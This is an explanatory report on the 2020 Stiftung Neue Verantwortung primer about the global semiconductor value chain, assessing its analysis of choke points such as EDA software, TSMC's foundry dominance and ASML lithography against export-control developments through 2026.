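# The Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's 2020 Primer on the Global Semiconductor Value Chain

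## What the Primer is and how it maps the chip industry

*The Global Semiconductor Value Chain: A Technology Primer for Policy Makers* (the Primer) is a 30-page guide to how companies make computer chips and which firms and countries each step depends on. Jan-Peter Kleinhans and Nurzat Baisakova (2020) wrote it for Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (SNV), a non-profit technology-policy think tank in Berlin that took the name interface in 2024. Semiconductors, or chips, are the processors, memory and other circuits inside everything from phones to power grids. The value chain is the steps that turn a chip design into a finished chip, and the suppliers each step relies on. Kleinhans and Baisakova found that no region has all of these steps on its own territory, and that governments had begun to exploit the resulting dependence.

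Neither author came from the chip industry. Kleinhans directed SNV's Technology and Geopolitics project. According to USCC's *Jan-Peter Kleinhans* (2022), a biography from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, he came to the subject through his work on 5G security and the trustworthiness of network equipment makers. Baisakova, the project's senior manager, had written her economics dissertation on the geopolitics of supply chains and food security in the post-Soviet states. Kleinhans and Baisakova disclose that five government bodies from four countries supported the project: the foreign ministries of Germany, Finland and Sweden, Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency, and the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs and Climate Policy. The Dutch ministry had an obvious interest because ASML, the sole maker of the most advanced lithography machines, is based in the Netherlands.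 The paper carries a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily those of the ministries.

The PDF is dated October 2020. The paper's page on interface's website gives 10 June 2020, which cannot be right because two endnotes link to articles from 15 and 18 September. SNV's *Governments' role in the global semiconductor value chain #2* (2022) also dates the Primer to October 2020 and lists it as the think tank's first publication on chips. Someone may have read 06.10.2020, the German form of 6 October, in the American order as 10 June, but this is a guess.

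The conflict between the United States and China largely explains the Primer's timing. Since 2019 the US government had imposed three export controls (rules that require a government licence before a sale) on the Chinese technology company Huawei. One aimed to cut off Huawei's access to American chip-design software, and another barred factories from using American equipment to make chips for Huawei. China imported $301 billion worth of chips in 2019, more than it spent on crude oil, and wanted to become self-reliant. In June 2020 Kotasthane and Kleinhans had already argued in *How Covid-19 Changes the Geopolitics of Semiconductor Supply Chains* that the industry had given up resilience for efficiency and was vulnerable to both the pandemic and export controls.

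The subject was newer in Europe. Kleinhans (2024) recalls in *The Missing Strategy in Europe's Chip Ambitions* that the European Commission's industrial strategy of March 2020 mentioned microelectronics only in passing. By July, Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, was calling for massive investment in European chipmaking and tying it to "digital sovereignty". Kleinhans and Baisakova wanted to establish what "digital sovereignty", "self-reliance" and "strategic autonomy" could mean in this industry.

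### The three production steps

Chip production consists of design, fabrication and assembly. In design, engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to draw and check the circuit, and they license ready-made blocks of circuitry from companies such as ARM in the United Kingdom. This work needs skilled people more than machinery. Kleinhans and Baisakova report that companies specialising in design typically spend a quarter of their revenue on research and development. They put the cost of designing a chip for the 5nm process node at more than $540 million in 2020, against about $170 million for a 10nm chip in 2016. A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. A smaller number of nanometres means a denser chip, though the number is more a name than a measurement.

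Fabrication happens in a fab, a factory that builds circuits on thin silicon discs called wafers. Machines deposit a layer of material, lithography equipment projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer with light, and etching equipment removes the material outside the pattern. Each wafer goes through hundreds of steps on dozens of types of equipment. The fab also needs a supply of wafers and a range of chemicals and gases, with impurities of one part per billion or less. A modern fab easily costs more than $15 billion, most of it for equipment.

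After a wafer leaves the fab, assembly companies cut it into individual chips, test them and package them to protect them from damage. These companies also buy equipment and chemicals, but on a much smaller scale than fabs do. A new production line cost between $100 million and $200 million in 2018. Labour matters more in assembly, and profit margins are lower.

Companies differ in how many of these steps they carry out. An integrated device manufacturer (IDM) carries out all three. A fabless company only designs chips and pays a contract manufacturer, called a foundry, to fabricate them. The foundry may package the chips itself or leave that to a specialist in assembly and testing.

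Kleinhans and Baisakova illustrate the difference with two American companies that sell competing processors for laptops and servers. Intel is an IDM and designs, fabricates and packages its processors mostly by itself. AMD is fabless, so it designs its processors but relies on TSMC to fabricate them in Taiwan and on SPIL, an assembly specialist, to package them. The difference matters greatly to a government concerned about supply, because a blockade of Taiwan would stop AMD's production at once, while Intel's fabs could keep running for as long as their foreign machines, wafers and chemicals lasted.

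### Counting the suppliers

The Primer's evidence is mainly market shares, which Kleinhans and Baisakova took from annual reports, market-research firms such as TrendForce and IC Insights, and industry statistics, mostly for 2019. They cover the main types of chip first, then the production steps and their inputs. They don't calculate a concentration index or model disruptions, so the figures show how many suppliers a market has but not how hard it would be to replace one, which they discuss in the text.

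Memory chips are the clearest case of consolidation. In 2005 the eight largest makers of DRAM, the short-term memory in every computing device, held 97% of a $25 billion market. By 2019 three companies, Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States, held 95% of a $62.5 billion market. DRAM is a commodity with fluctuating prices, production lines age quickly, and a manufacturer has to keep pace with Samsung to stay profitable. The silicon wafer market also consolidated. More than 20 companies supplied wafers in the 1990s, and five controlled 90% of the market three decades later. Since wafers account for only 5–10% of a fab's operating costs, Kleinhans and Baisakova expected little change in that market.

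By contrast, the ten largest suppliers of analog chips held only 62% of their market in 2019. Analog chips connect digital circuits to the physical world by handling signals such as sound, radio waves and electric current. They do not depend on the newest process node, so their suppliers can avoid the most expensive investments. These suppliers compete on knowledge of a particular field. A supplier of car chips, for instance, may have to keep making the same part for up to 30 years without changing the process.

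From these shares Kleinhans and Baisakova build up a picture of each country or region:

| Country or region | Strong positions | Gaps and dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Chip design, EDA software, equipment, large IDMs | Fabless companies rely on Taiwanese foundries |
| Taiwan | Contract chipmaking, assembly, chip design | Few IDMs; foundries rely on foreign equipment, chemicals and wafers |
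| South Korea | Memory chips; second-largest foundry business | No substantial fabless industry; few suppliers of chemicals and wafers |
| Japan | Wafers (over half the market), chemicals, equipment | Minor role in chip design |
| Europe | Car chips, sensors, lithography machines, chemicals | Far behind in cutting-edge fabrication and in chip design |
| China | Chip design (15% of fabless sales) and assembly | Small presence elsewhere; high dependence on foreign suppliers |

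The United States comes closest to a complete set, and even there, Kleinhans and Baisakova conclude, self-reliance is nowhere near.

A table oversimplifies some entries. ARM had its headquarters in the United Kingdom, some of its research in the United States and a Japanese owner, SoftBank, which was trying to sell it to the American company Nvidia. China's wafer capacity was close to overtaking Japan's, but most of it belonged to foreign companies with fabs in China. Kleinhans and Baisakova clearly overstate the case when they write that South Korea has no equipment vendors. *The South Korea-Japan Trade Dispute in Context* (Goodman, Kim and VerWey 2019), a working paper by US International Trade Commission staff that the Primer cites on another point, places the country among the five largest exporters of chipmaking equipment in 2014–18. Foreign-owned plants may explain some of those exports,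 but probably not all.

### What makes a choke point

Kleinhans and Baisakova define a choke point as a technology or process step with only one or two suppliers in the world. ASML's most advanced lithography machines fit the definition, as does contract fabrication of the most advanced chips, which only TSMC and Samsung offered.

EDA software is Kleinhans and Baisakova's main example of a choke point that a government has exploited, but it does not fit their definition. Cadence, Synopsys and Mentor dominate the market. If only the number of suppliers mattered, a chip designer who lost access to one could try the other two. Huawei could not do this, because all three operate from the United States (Mentor still does, although the German company Siemens bought it in 2017) and a single American rule binds them all. Kleinhans and Baisakova give this reason for calling EDA software a choke point,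 but they leave it out of the definition.

Concentration in few firms and concentration under one government are separate problems. A fire, an earthquake or a bankruptcy can interrupt supply in a market with few firms. If all the important firms are under one government's jurisdiction, that government can deliberately cut off supply, and the number of firms makes little difference. DRAM also has three main suppliers, but they are based in two countries, so Micron could still sell if South Korea banned exports.

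Even the location of the firms does not fully show which government can control supply. Neither TSMC nor Samsung is American, yet the US government could stop both from making chips for Huawei because their fabs use American equipment. A better test would be which country's law reaches all the suppliers, either directly or through an input they need. Kleinhans moved some way towards this test in a companion article of 19 October 2020, *Geopolitics of the Global Semiconductor Value Chain*, which describes areas under the dominance of "a few companies or countries". SNV's 2022 paper has governments examine concentration by company and by geography when they map a market.

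### Weaponized interdependence and the Japanese chemicals

The Primer closes by referring to the theory of "weaponized interdependence", which puts legal authority at the centre. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the term as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others. The term comes from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, whose *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) starts from how global economic networks grow. Newcomers tend to connect to the participants that already have the most connections, a service often becomes more useful as more people join it, and central firms learn faster than others. Over time, a few hubs emerge that are very hard to avoid.

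A state with authority over a hub can use it in two ways if its domestic institutions let it give the hub orders. It can collect the information that passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. In their case study of financial messaging, the US government and its allies could do both. In their case study of the internet, the US government could oblige companies to hand over information but had no institutions for demanding that they shut other states out.

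Farrell and Newman did not include chips among their cases. They mention global supply chains only as an area where anecdotal evidence suggested a similar pattern, and they exclude commodity markets with many suppliers and no need for shared infrastructure. Applying their theory to chips therefore extends it. The theory fits EDA software well because there are few providers, they have close ties to every fab, and one government has jurisdiction over them. Kleinhans and Baisakova, however, left open whether the export bans of 2019 and 2020 were isolated incidents or the start of a trend.

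The Primer's example from outside the United States is a dispute between Japan and South Korea. On 1 July 2019 the Japanese government announced that exporters would need a separate licence for each shipment to South Korea of three chemicals: hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans wafers; photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used in lithography; and fluorinated polyimides, plastics used mostly in displays. Japan's stated reason was that South Korea had failed to prevent the resale of strategic goods. Analysts traced the move to an older dispute over compensation for Koreans whom Japan had subjected to forced labour before and during the Second World War.

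The chemicals also don't meet the "one or two suppliers" criterion. Goodman and colleagues cite Japanese media reports that Japan made about 70% of the world's hydrogen fluoride for etching and about 90% of its photoresists, but several Japanese companies shared that business, all under the same licensing authority. A complete stoppage could have cost South Korea up to $8.4 billion a month in exports of chips and display parts, roughly 250 times the $33.6 million that Japanese suppliers would have lost.

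The stoppage did not happen, and by August 2019 the Japanese government had approved some shipments. In *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, Makioka and Zhang (2023) compared trade before and after the restrictions. They found that Japanese exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea fell by 87.9%, with no comparable fall for polyimides or photoresists. South Korean buyers turned to suppliers in Belgium, the United States and Taiwan, and production inside South Korea rose. The polyimide result is weak evidence because the customs category covers many other products, which could hide a decline. The photoresist result is stronger evidence. South Korea bought 88% of its photoresist imports from Japan in 2018, so refusing licences would have done it serious harm, and the continuing trade suggests that Japan largely chose not to refuse them.

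The case also does not fit the theory well. Farrell and Newman distinguish hub power from ordinary bilateral dependence, in which one country needs a good from another and has no substitute. Japan's large world shares gave it something like a hub, but it used them only against South Korea, which found substitutes for at least one of the three chemicals. Kleinhans and Baisakova noted that South Korean industry had responded by investing in domestic supply.

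Kleinhans and Baisakova end the Primer with three questions for governments: how trade and foreign policy can maintain access to foreign suppliers, how industrial policy can strengthen domestic companies so that a country gains leverage by holding key positions in the chain, and how to make the chain more resilient, above all in contract chipmaking, where production is highly concentrated. They leave the answers to later SNV publications and do not rank the three aims, which can conflict. For example, when South Korea found other sources of hydrogen fluoride, its supply became safer but Japan lost some of its leverage.

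## Design software and contract chipmaking

The US government used EDA software and contract chipmaking as choke points against Huawei. The two are closely connected because engineers design an advanced chip for one foundry's process, using data that only that foundry can supply. A company that loses its foundry therefore can't simply take the finished design to another one.

### How design software produces a layout

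Engineers first write code that describes what the circuit should do at each tick of its clock. The code looks much like a computer program and contains no transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. Simulation software runs the code on test cases so that the engineers can find mistakes before the chip is made. A mistake in a finished chip can mean paying for new masks, the plates that carry the circuit pattern for lithography, and waiting months for new wafers.

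A synthesis program then translates the code into logic gates, small groups of transistors that each perform one simple operation. It picks the gates from a library of predesigned cells, which lists each cell's size, speed and power consumption in one manufacturing process. A place-and-route program then gives every cell a position on the chip and draws the wires between cells across a dozen or more layers of metal. A large processor has billions of transistors, too many to draw by hand.

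In the last stage, timing software checks whether every signal arrives before the next clock tick. Other programs compare the layout with the list of gates and test every shape against the foundry's design rules, such as the minimum width of a wire. Once the layout passes, the design company sends the file to the foundry.

Only the original code is largely independent of the factory. The cell data, wire data and design rules come from the foundry and its partners, and they differ even between two processes with the same name. Kleinhans and Baisakova write that moving a design from Samsung's 7nm process to TSMC's 7nm process requires an almost complete redesign, which takes years for a cutting-edge chip. They are right about the layout, but "years" may be too pessimistic. Qualcomm announced a phone processor on Samsung's 4nm process in late 2021 and a close relative of it on TSMC's 4nm process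 in May 2022. Few companies can pay for both versions, though, and Qualcomm must have begun the TSMC one well before the Samsung one came out, so a company that lost its foundry without warning would need much longer than the six months between the two announcements.

EDA vendors also need close contact with the foundries, because they adapt their tools to each process node while the foundry is still developing it. Kleinhans and Baisakova use this to explain why the three main vendors are so hard to challenge. They cite figures from Synopsys and Cadence that put research spending at more than 35% of revenue, the highest share in the value chain. Synopsys alone had acquired more than 46 companies or technologies since 2010, and it said that almost every design at 12nm and below used its software. A newcomer would have to match that research without comparable revenue and persuade foundries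 to share their process data.

The steep rise in design costs between 10nm and 5nm is weaker evidence. The Primer's $540 million for 2020 is a forecast, because it comes from a 2018 article, published two years before 5nm chips went on sale. The figure also doesn't show how much of the money goes to EDA vendors. The rise in costs does help to explain why most design companies commit to a single foundry.

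### The rules against HiSilicon

HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design subsidiary, relied on American EDA software and on TSMC. If it had been an independent, publicly traded company, it would have been among the five largest fabless companies in the world. In May 2019 the US Department of Commerce put Huawei on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that companies need a licence to supply with American products. HiSilicon lost access to software updates from Synopsys. Kleinhans and Baisakova write that the software ban made it "almost impossible" for HiSilicon to design modern chips.

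In a May 2020 press release, *Commerce Addresses Huawei’s Efforts to Undermine Entity List*, the U.S. Department of Commerce complained that Huawei was still designing chips with American software and having foreign foundries make them on American equipment. Software that a company has already installed keeps working, at least until the licence runs out or the engineers need support for a new process node. A government can stop the supply of chips from a foundry much faster, because the foundry has to keep making wafers.

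The department therefore amended the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to goods made abroad with certain American technology. The amendment covered chip designs that HiSilicon produced with specified American software, and chips that foreign foundries made to Huawei's specifications on specified American equipment. TSMC now needed a US licence to ship such chips to Huawei, even if they never entered the United States. Foundries had 120 days to deliver chips they had begun producing by 15 May.

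Huawei could still buy chips that other companies had designed. The U.S. Department of Commerce restricted these purchases in August 2020 in an announcement titled *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology*. Suppliers now needed a licence for any foreign-made chip that depended on the specified American software or technology if a listed Huawei company was a party to the sale or would use the chip in its products. The department also added 38 Huawei affiliates in 21 countries to the list.

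Because nearly all advanced chip designers use American EDA software, the August rule also covered processors from companies such as MediaTek in Taiwan. This legal authority over other companies' chips probably hurt Huawei more than losing the updates did.

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, and HiSilicon went about three years without a manufacturer for new advanced phone processors. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a HiSilicon processor that SMIC, China's largest foundry, had made on a 7nm process. HiSilicon's engineers had evidently kept designing, so "almost impossible" was too strong. It is not publicly known whether they used older American software, Chinese tools or both.

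A ban on one customer also depends on the foundry knowing who the customer is. In October 2024 the analysis firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip from TSMC inside. TSMC cut off another Chinese designer, Sophgo, whose order appeared to match the chip, though Sophgo denied any dealings with Huawei. In January 2025 the Commerce Department responded with a rule for all foundries. A foundry must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless an approved or authorised company designed it or the foundry can show otherwise.

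The department tightened this presumption on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert, foundries and packaging companies now have fewer ways to rebut it, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), states that its purpose is to oversee companies from certain countries that use advanced chip production in third countries. The early export bans were not isolated incidents, a question Kleinhans and Baisakova had left open. US control over foundries has grown from a measure against one company into a general system of checking customers.

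### Design software after 2020

In August 2022 the US government announced an export control on EDA software for chips with gate-all-around transistors. In these transistors the gate, which switches the current on and off, surrounds the channel on every side. Samsung had just introduced the design at 3nm, and TSMC later adopted it at 2nm. No Chinese foundry could make such chips in volume, so the rule mainly restricted future designs. Chinese companies could still buy tools for older types of transistor.

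A much broader ban followed in May 2025, when the Commerce Department told the three main vendors they needed licences to sell EDA software to China. Synopsys suspended its sales there. The department withdrew the requirement in early July, after about six weeks, as part of a trade arrangement in which China agreed to ease its controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. The episode is a clear case of a government using a choke point to bargain, and it showed that China had leverage in rare earths, a market the Primer does not discuss.

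The threat gave Chinese companies another reason to buy domestic software, but replacing the American tools is slow. Huawei announced in March 2023 that it and Chinese partners had largely developed their own tools for chips at 14nm and above. Empyrean, the best-known Chinese vendor, was strongest in software for analog chips and flat-panel displays. The US government put it on the Entity List in December 2024. Chinese vendors have made real progress since 2020, but they don't have a complete set of tools for the most advanced digital chips, where a vendor also needs the cooperation of a leading foundry.

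American vendors still want to sell in China. IT之家's *新思科技拟寻求与中国AI实验室合作，在华加速芯片设计* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Nikkei Asia report, describes Synopsys's plans to work with Chinese AI laboratories on design tools for local customers. Synopsys had agreed with OpenAI on 30 September to develop GPT-Synopsys, an AI model to automate chip design, and wanted something similar for China.

Some observers think that AI could replace conventional EDA software, which would weaken the choke point. Synopsys expects the opposite for now, forecasting 15% revenue growth, to $11.15 billion, in its 2027 financial year. AI may well make it easier for a new company to write design software, but the company would still need accurate data on each foundry's process, which even a good language model does not provide.

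### The foundry forecast after six years

Kleinhans and Baisakova thought it "highly unlikely" that the foundry market would change significantly in the next five to ten years. TSMC already had more than half of it. Only TSMC and Samsung offered contract production at 7nm and below, because GlobalFoundries had stopped developing its 7nm process in 2018 and Intel did not offer its advanced fabs to other companies. TSMC expected its next fab, for 3nm chips, to cost about $19.5 billion. Besides money, a newcomer would need manufacturing experience and customers willing to design for its process.

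The primer reports that the five companies with the most wafer capacity had 53% of the world total in 2019, up from 36% in 2009. Four of the five were memory manufacturers, and only TSMC was mainly a foundry. The increase therefore shows consolidation in chipmaking as a whole, much of it in memory, and is only limited evidence of consolidation among foundries.

The forecast itself has held up well. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC far ahead of every competitor in the second quarter of 2026:

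| Foundry | Revenue | Market share | Main sources of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | $40.2 billion | 72.5% | AI processors, new iPhones |
| Samsung | $3.3 billion | 5.9% | New advanced orders, higher prices |
| SMIC | $3.0 billion | 5.4% | PCs, supporting chips for AI servers, flash memory |
| UMC | $2.2 billion | 3.9% | PCs, consumer electronics, server chips |
| GlobalFoundries | $1.8 billion | 3.2% | Consumer electronics, supporting chips for AI servers |

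Kleinhans and Baisakova did not foresee how much further TSMC would pull ahead. Counterpoint Research's *Global Pure-Foundry Market Share* shows TSMC's share rising from 65% in the second quarter of 2024 to 73% two years later. 박 (2026), in *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*, an article on the Korean news site iNews24, reports that TSMC's newest processes, those at 7nm and below, brought in 79% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 66.4%.

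Samsung still offers the most advanced processes, but it is a weaker alternative than the Primer suggests. According to Counterpoint Research, its market share fell from 10% to 7% between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2026, and its main task is to improve the yield of its 2nm process, the proportion of chips that work. A low yield raises the cost of each usable chip and makes delivery less certain. There are some signs of recovery. Tesla agreed in 2025 to buy $16.5 billion of chips from Samsung, and TrendForce's *Foundry Market Bulletin* (2026) notes progress with 2nm production at Samsung's site in Taylor, Texas.

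Two other companies have tried to enter the leading-edge foundry market. Intel opened its fabs to outside customers in 2021, and in 2025 it began production on 18A, a process meant to compete with TSMC's 2nm. The US government took about a 10% stake in Intel that year. Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 with government support, made its first 2nm test transistors in 2025 and planned mass production for 2027. Neither is on TrendForce's list of the ten largest foundries, although the tenth had only $432 million in revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Intel's fabs still make mostly Intel's own chips. If either company wins large outside orders, the Primer's ten-year forecast could still prove wrong.

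### What blacklisting did to SMIC

In 2019 SMIC had just started 14nm production, more than four years after TSMC, and earned 90% of its revenue from 40nm and older processes. Kleinhans and Baisakova wrote that its progress to 7nm would largely depend on whether the US government blacklisted it, because blacklisting would cut off its access to critical American equipment.

The US government put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, but it did not cut off all equipment. Officials would normally refuse licences for items needed only for chips at 10nm and below, and would judge other applications case by case. SMIC then reached 7nm without EUV machines. The Primer was right that US policy would slow the company down, but wrong to treat blacklisting as a complete loss of supply. SMIC's case fits the general conclusion of Wessner (2026), *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology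 Competition*, that chip controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure a lasting American lead.

SMIC is doing well commercially. Its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with 90.8% of it from China (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). Its fabs ran at 97.3% of capacity, according to *中芯国际2026年第三季度业绩成色如何？* (2026) from 凤凰网财经, part of the Chinese news portal Phoenix. Full fabs matter because the machines cost the same whether or not they are busy, and depreciation and amortisation made up about 42% of SMIC's cost of sales. Its gross margin rose to 29.9%, still less than half of TSMC's.

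Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) calls it notable that SMIC is closing in on Samsung's revenue given the US restrictions. This is less surprising because much of SMIC's recent growth came from power-management chips, controllers and specialised memory, which do not need the most advanced processes and which US controls mostly do not restrict. Similar revenue does not mean that SMIC has caught up with Samsung's technology. TSMC earned almost 15 times as much as SMIC in the third quarter.

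### AI chips, memory and packaging

The Primer's short passage on AI chips is outdated. Kleinhans and Baisakova describe them as application-specific chips, which do one kind of task very well, and report that more than 100 companies were designing them with no dominant architecture yet. They do not mention graphics processing units (GPUs), although Nvidia's GPUs were already the usual choice for training large AI models in 2020. Nvidia developed GPUs for computer graphics, but they also suit neural networks because they can do thousands of simple calculations at once.

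Nvidia's CUDA software platform strengthened its position because programmers had used it since 2007, and moving their work to another company's chips took time and money. Kleinhans and Baisakova explain the same effect for PC processors, where competitors to Intel and AMD have to persuade developers to rewrite their programs, but they do not apply the argument to AI.

The primer's attention to application-specific chips was still reasonable. It noted that Alphabet, Amazon and other large technology companies had begun designing their own processors, and Counterpoint Research names both GPUs and application-specific chips as drivers of foundry growth in early 2026. The difference between the two types of chip also matters less to a government worried about supply, because an AI company can switch from Nvidia's GPUs to Google's processors and still depend on TSMC.

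AI processors also made high-bandwidth memory (HBM) more important. To keep fast processors from waiting for data, manufacturers stack several DRAM chips and place the stack right next to the processor, with thousands of connections between them. The Primer does not mention HBM, but its DRAM figures indicate how concentrated HBM supply is, because the three companies that dominate DRAM also make nearly all HBM. The newest generation, HBM4, also needs a logic chip at the bottom of each stack. These chips now bring orders to Samsung's foundry business and make some memory makers newly dependent on foundries. US export rules now have a separate category for HBM.

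Companies use advanced packaging to connect the processor and the memory. In TSMC's version, called CoWoS, both sit on a thin piece of silicon whose very fine wiring carries far more data than an ordinary circuit board could. The work requires expensive equipment and precise processes similar to those in a fab. Counterpoint Research reports tight supply of advanced packaging in 2026 even as TSMC adds capacity.

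For ordinary packaging, Kleinhans and Baisakova were right to call assembly labour-intensive and low-margin. It was also one of the less concentrated parts of the value chain, although by their own figures the 20 largest specialists increased their share from 70% in 2009 to 92% in 2019. Taiwanese companies had 53% of the market and Chinese companies more than 19%. In only a few lines, they also noted that foundries had started to package advanced phone chips themselves, and correctly concluded that this would make foundries more important.

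The dependence on Taiwan now extends to packaging for AI processors. When TSMC began making Nvidia's Blackwell processors in Arizona in 2025, it still had to send the wafers to Taiwan for advanced packaging.

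## ASML and lithography machines

Every foundry that makes the most advanced chips buys its lithography machines from ASML, a company in the Dutch town of Veldhoven. Kleinhans and Baisakova write that ASML has a monopoly on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the latest generation, and competes with Japan's Nikon and Canon in lithography as a whole. They call EUV equipment "essential" for chips smaller than 7nm. They also say it is hard to configure and maintain, which is why ASML had just opened a training centre for EUV engineers next to TSMC in Taiwan.

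The primer also describes ASML's dependence on its suppliers and customers. The company had 5,000 suppliers across Europe, the United States and Asia, and some EUV parts had only one supplier in the world. South Korea and Taiwan accounted for almost 64% of its sales in 2019, since only Samsung, TSMC and Intel were building cutting-edge fabs. Kleinhans and Baisakova use ASML mainly to show that equipment makers and fabs are equally dependent on each other.

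### How an EUV machine works

A lithography machine projects a shrunken image of a mask onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The finest pattern it can print in one exposure follows from a short formula:

smallest feature = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The smallest feature here is half the distance at which a pattern of parallel lines repeats. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The factor k1 covers everything else, such as the mask, the coating and the angle of the light. Engineers can lower it with effort, but for a single exposure it cannot go below 0.25. With a realistic k1 of 0.3, the formula gives these results:

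| Machine | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Smallest feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV immersion | 193nm | 1.35 | about 43nm |
| EUV | 13.5nm | 0.33 | about 12nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5nm | 0.55 | about 7nm |

DUV, or deep ultraviolet, is the older kind of light. Immersion machines hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture (NA) above 1, the limit in air. EUV optics have a much smaller aperture, but the wavelength is 14 times shorter, so they can still print finer features. High-NA machines are ASML's newest type, and the company shipped the first one to Intel at the end of 2023.

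Producing light at 13.5nm is difficult. A generator fires about 50,000 droplets of molten tin per second into a vacuum chamber, where a powerful laser hits each droplet twice. The first pulse is weak and flattens the droplet into a disc. The second is much stronger and turns the disc into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost many of their electrons. The plasma emits EUV light, which a curved mirror collects and sends towards the mask.

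Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. The German company Zeiss makes these mirrors from dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each only a few nanometres thick. Every layer reflects a little light, and the spacing makes the reflections reinforce one another. Even so, each mirror reflects only about 70% of the light that reaches it. After ten mirrors less than 3% remains, so the light source has to be very strong.

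### Making advanced chips without EUV

TSMC made its first 7nm chips in 2018 with DUV machines alone. The tightest wires in that process repeat every 40nm, which corresponds to a feature size of 20nm in the formula, less than half the smallest size one immersion exposure can print. TSMC made features this small by patterning a single layer in several rounds. A fab can print half the lines in one exposure and the other half, slightly shifted, in another. It can also print a line once, coat both its sides with a thin film and then remove the original line, leaving two thinner lines.

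Each round needs more deposition and etching, and often another mask, so wafers spend longer in the fab and the same machines produce fewer of them per month. The rounds also have to line up to within a few nanometres, and errors add up. If ten extra steps each spoiled 2% of the chips, for example, the fab would lose about 18% of its output. A single EUV exposure can replace three or four DUV exposures.

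SMIC used the same methods for the 7nm processor in Huawei's 2023 phone, which is consistent with Kleinhans and Baisakova's claim that EUV is essential only for chips smaller than 7nm. SMIC's next process is a better test of that claim. TechInsights identified it in a Huawei phone processor in late 2025 and found it denser than SMIC's 7nm process but much less dense than the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2024, citing people close to SMIC, that the company charged 40–50% more than TSMC for 7nm and 5nm production and that its yield was less than a third of TSMC's. SMIC does not publish its yields, and they have probably improved since.

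"Essential" is therefore right for a foundry that has to compete on cost but too strong for SMIC, which has state support and a customer, Huawei, that cannot go to TSMC. The specialist blogger @lithos_graphein (2026), in *Lithography War*, also credits Chinese fabs with following basic working principles that most Western fabs are unwilling to follow. But Liu (2026), in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*, sees a limit to how far Chinese chipmakers can advance with older equipment, particularly as access to DUV machines tightens.

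SMIC's success made immersion machines a choke point as well. Only ASML and Nikon make these machines, which therefore meet the Primer's criterion of having one or two suppliers. Kleinhans and Baisakova missed this because they named Nikon and Canon as ASML's competitors without distinguishing immersion machines, which Canon does not make, from simpler ones.

### The licence the Primer leaves out

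Kleinhans and Baisakova name EDA software, Japanese chemicals and American manufacturing equipment as choke points that governments had used. They do not discuss Dutch export licensing, although it had already held up the sale of an EUV machine to China.

SMIC had ordered the machine in 2018 for about $120 million. ASML needed a Dutch export licence because EUV equipment is on an international control list of goods with both civilian and military uses. The Dutch government granted the licence but did not renew it when it expired in mid-2019. In January 2020, nine months before the Primer came out, Reuters reported that US officials had lobbied hard against the sale, including at a meeting between the secretary of state and the Dutch prime minister.

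According to Reuters, those officials had first tried to block the machine under American law. US rules then covered a foreign product bound for China if American parts made up more than 25% of its value, but a Commerce Department audit found the machine fell below this threshold. The US government had to persuade the Dutch government because it could not order ASML directly.

The case would have shown European readers that one of their own governments controlled a choke point and was already under pressure to use it. Kleinhans and Baisakova write that any of the main chip-producing countries, Europe included, could disrupt the value chain through export controls, but they do not apply this to the Netherlands.

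### From EUV to DUV

Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that ASML has still never shipped an EUV machine to China. The dispute is now over DUV machines. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales of American chipmaking equipment to advanced Chinese fabs, then pressed the Netherlands and Japan to adopt similar restrictions. From September 2023 ASML needed a Dutch licence to export its newer immersion machines, starting with the NXT:2000i.

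Two slightly older models, the 1970i and 1980i, still needed no Dutch licence, although fabs can use them for 7nm chips too. In October 2023 the US government closed this gap for sales to advanced Chinese fabs. Germann, Rolf and colleagues (2024), in *A Chip War Made in Germany?*, point out that the American rule applies to one type of lithography equipment even if it contains no American parts. The 25% threshold that had protected ASML in 2019 therefore no longer protected sales of these machines. In September 2024 the Dutch government extended its licensing to both models, so ASML now applied to the Dutch authorities for permission instead of the American ones. This restored Dutch control over the decision, though on terms close to those already set by the US.

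Meanwhile, Chinese fabs bought whatever machines they still could. China made up more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024 and, according to Stanciuc, nearly a third in 2025. ASML expects the share to fall to about 20% in 2026, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. Demand for AI chips has increased ASML's sales elsewhere, which lowers China's share even if Chinese fabs buy as much as before. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expects new Chinese fabs to support demand in 2027 and beyond.

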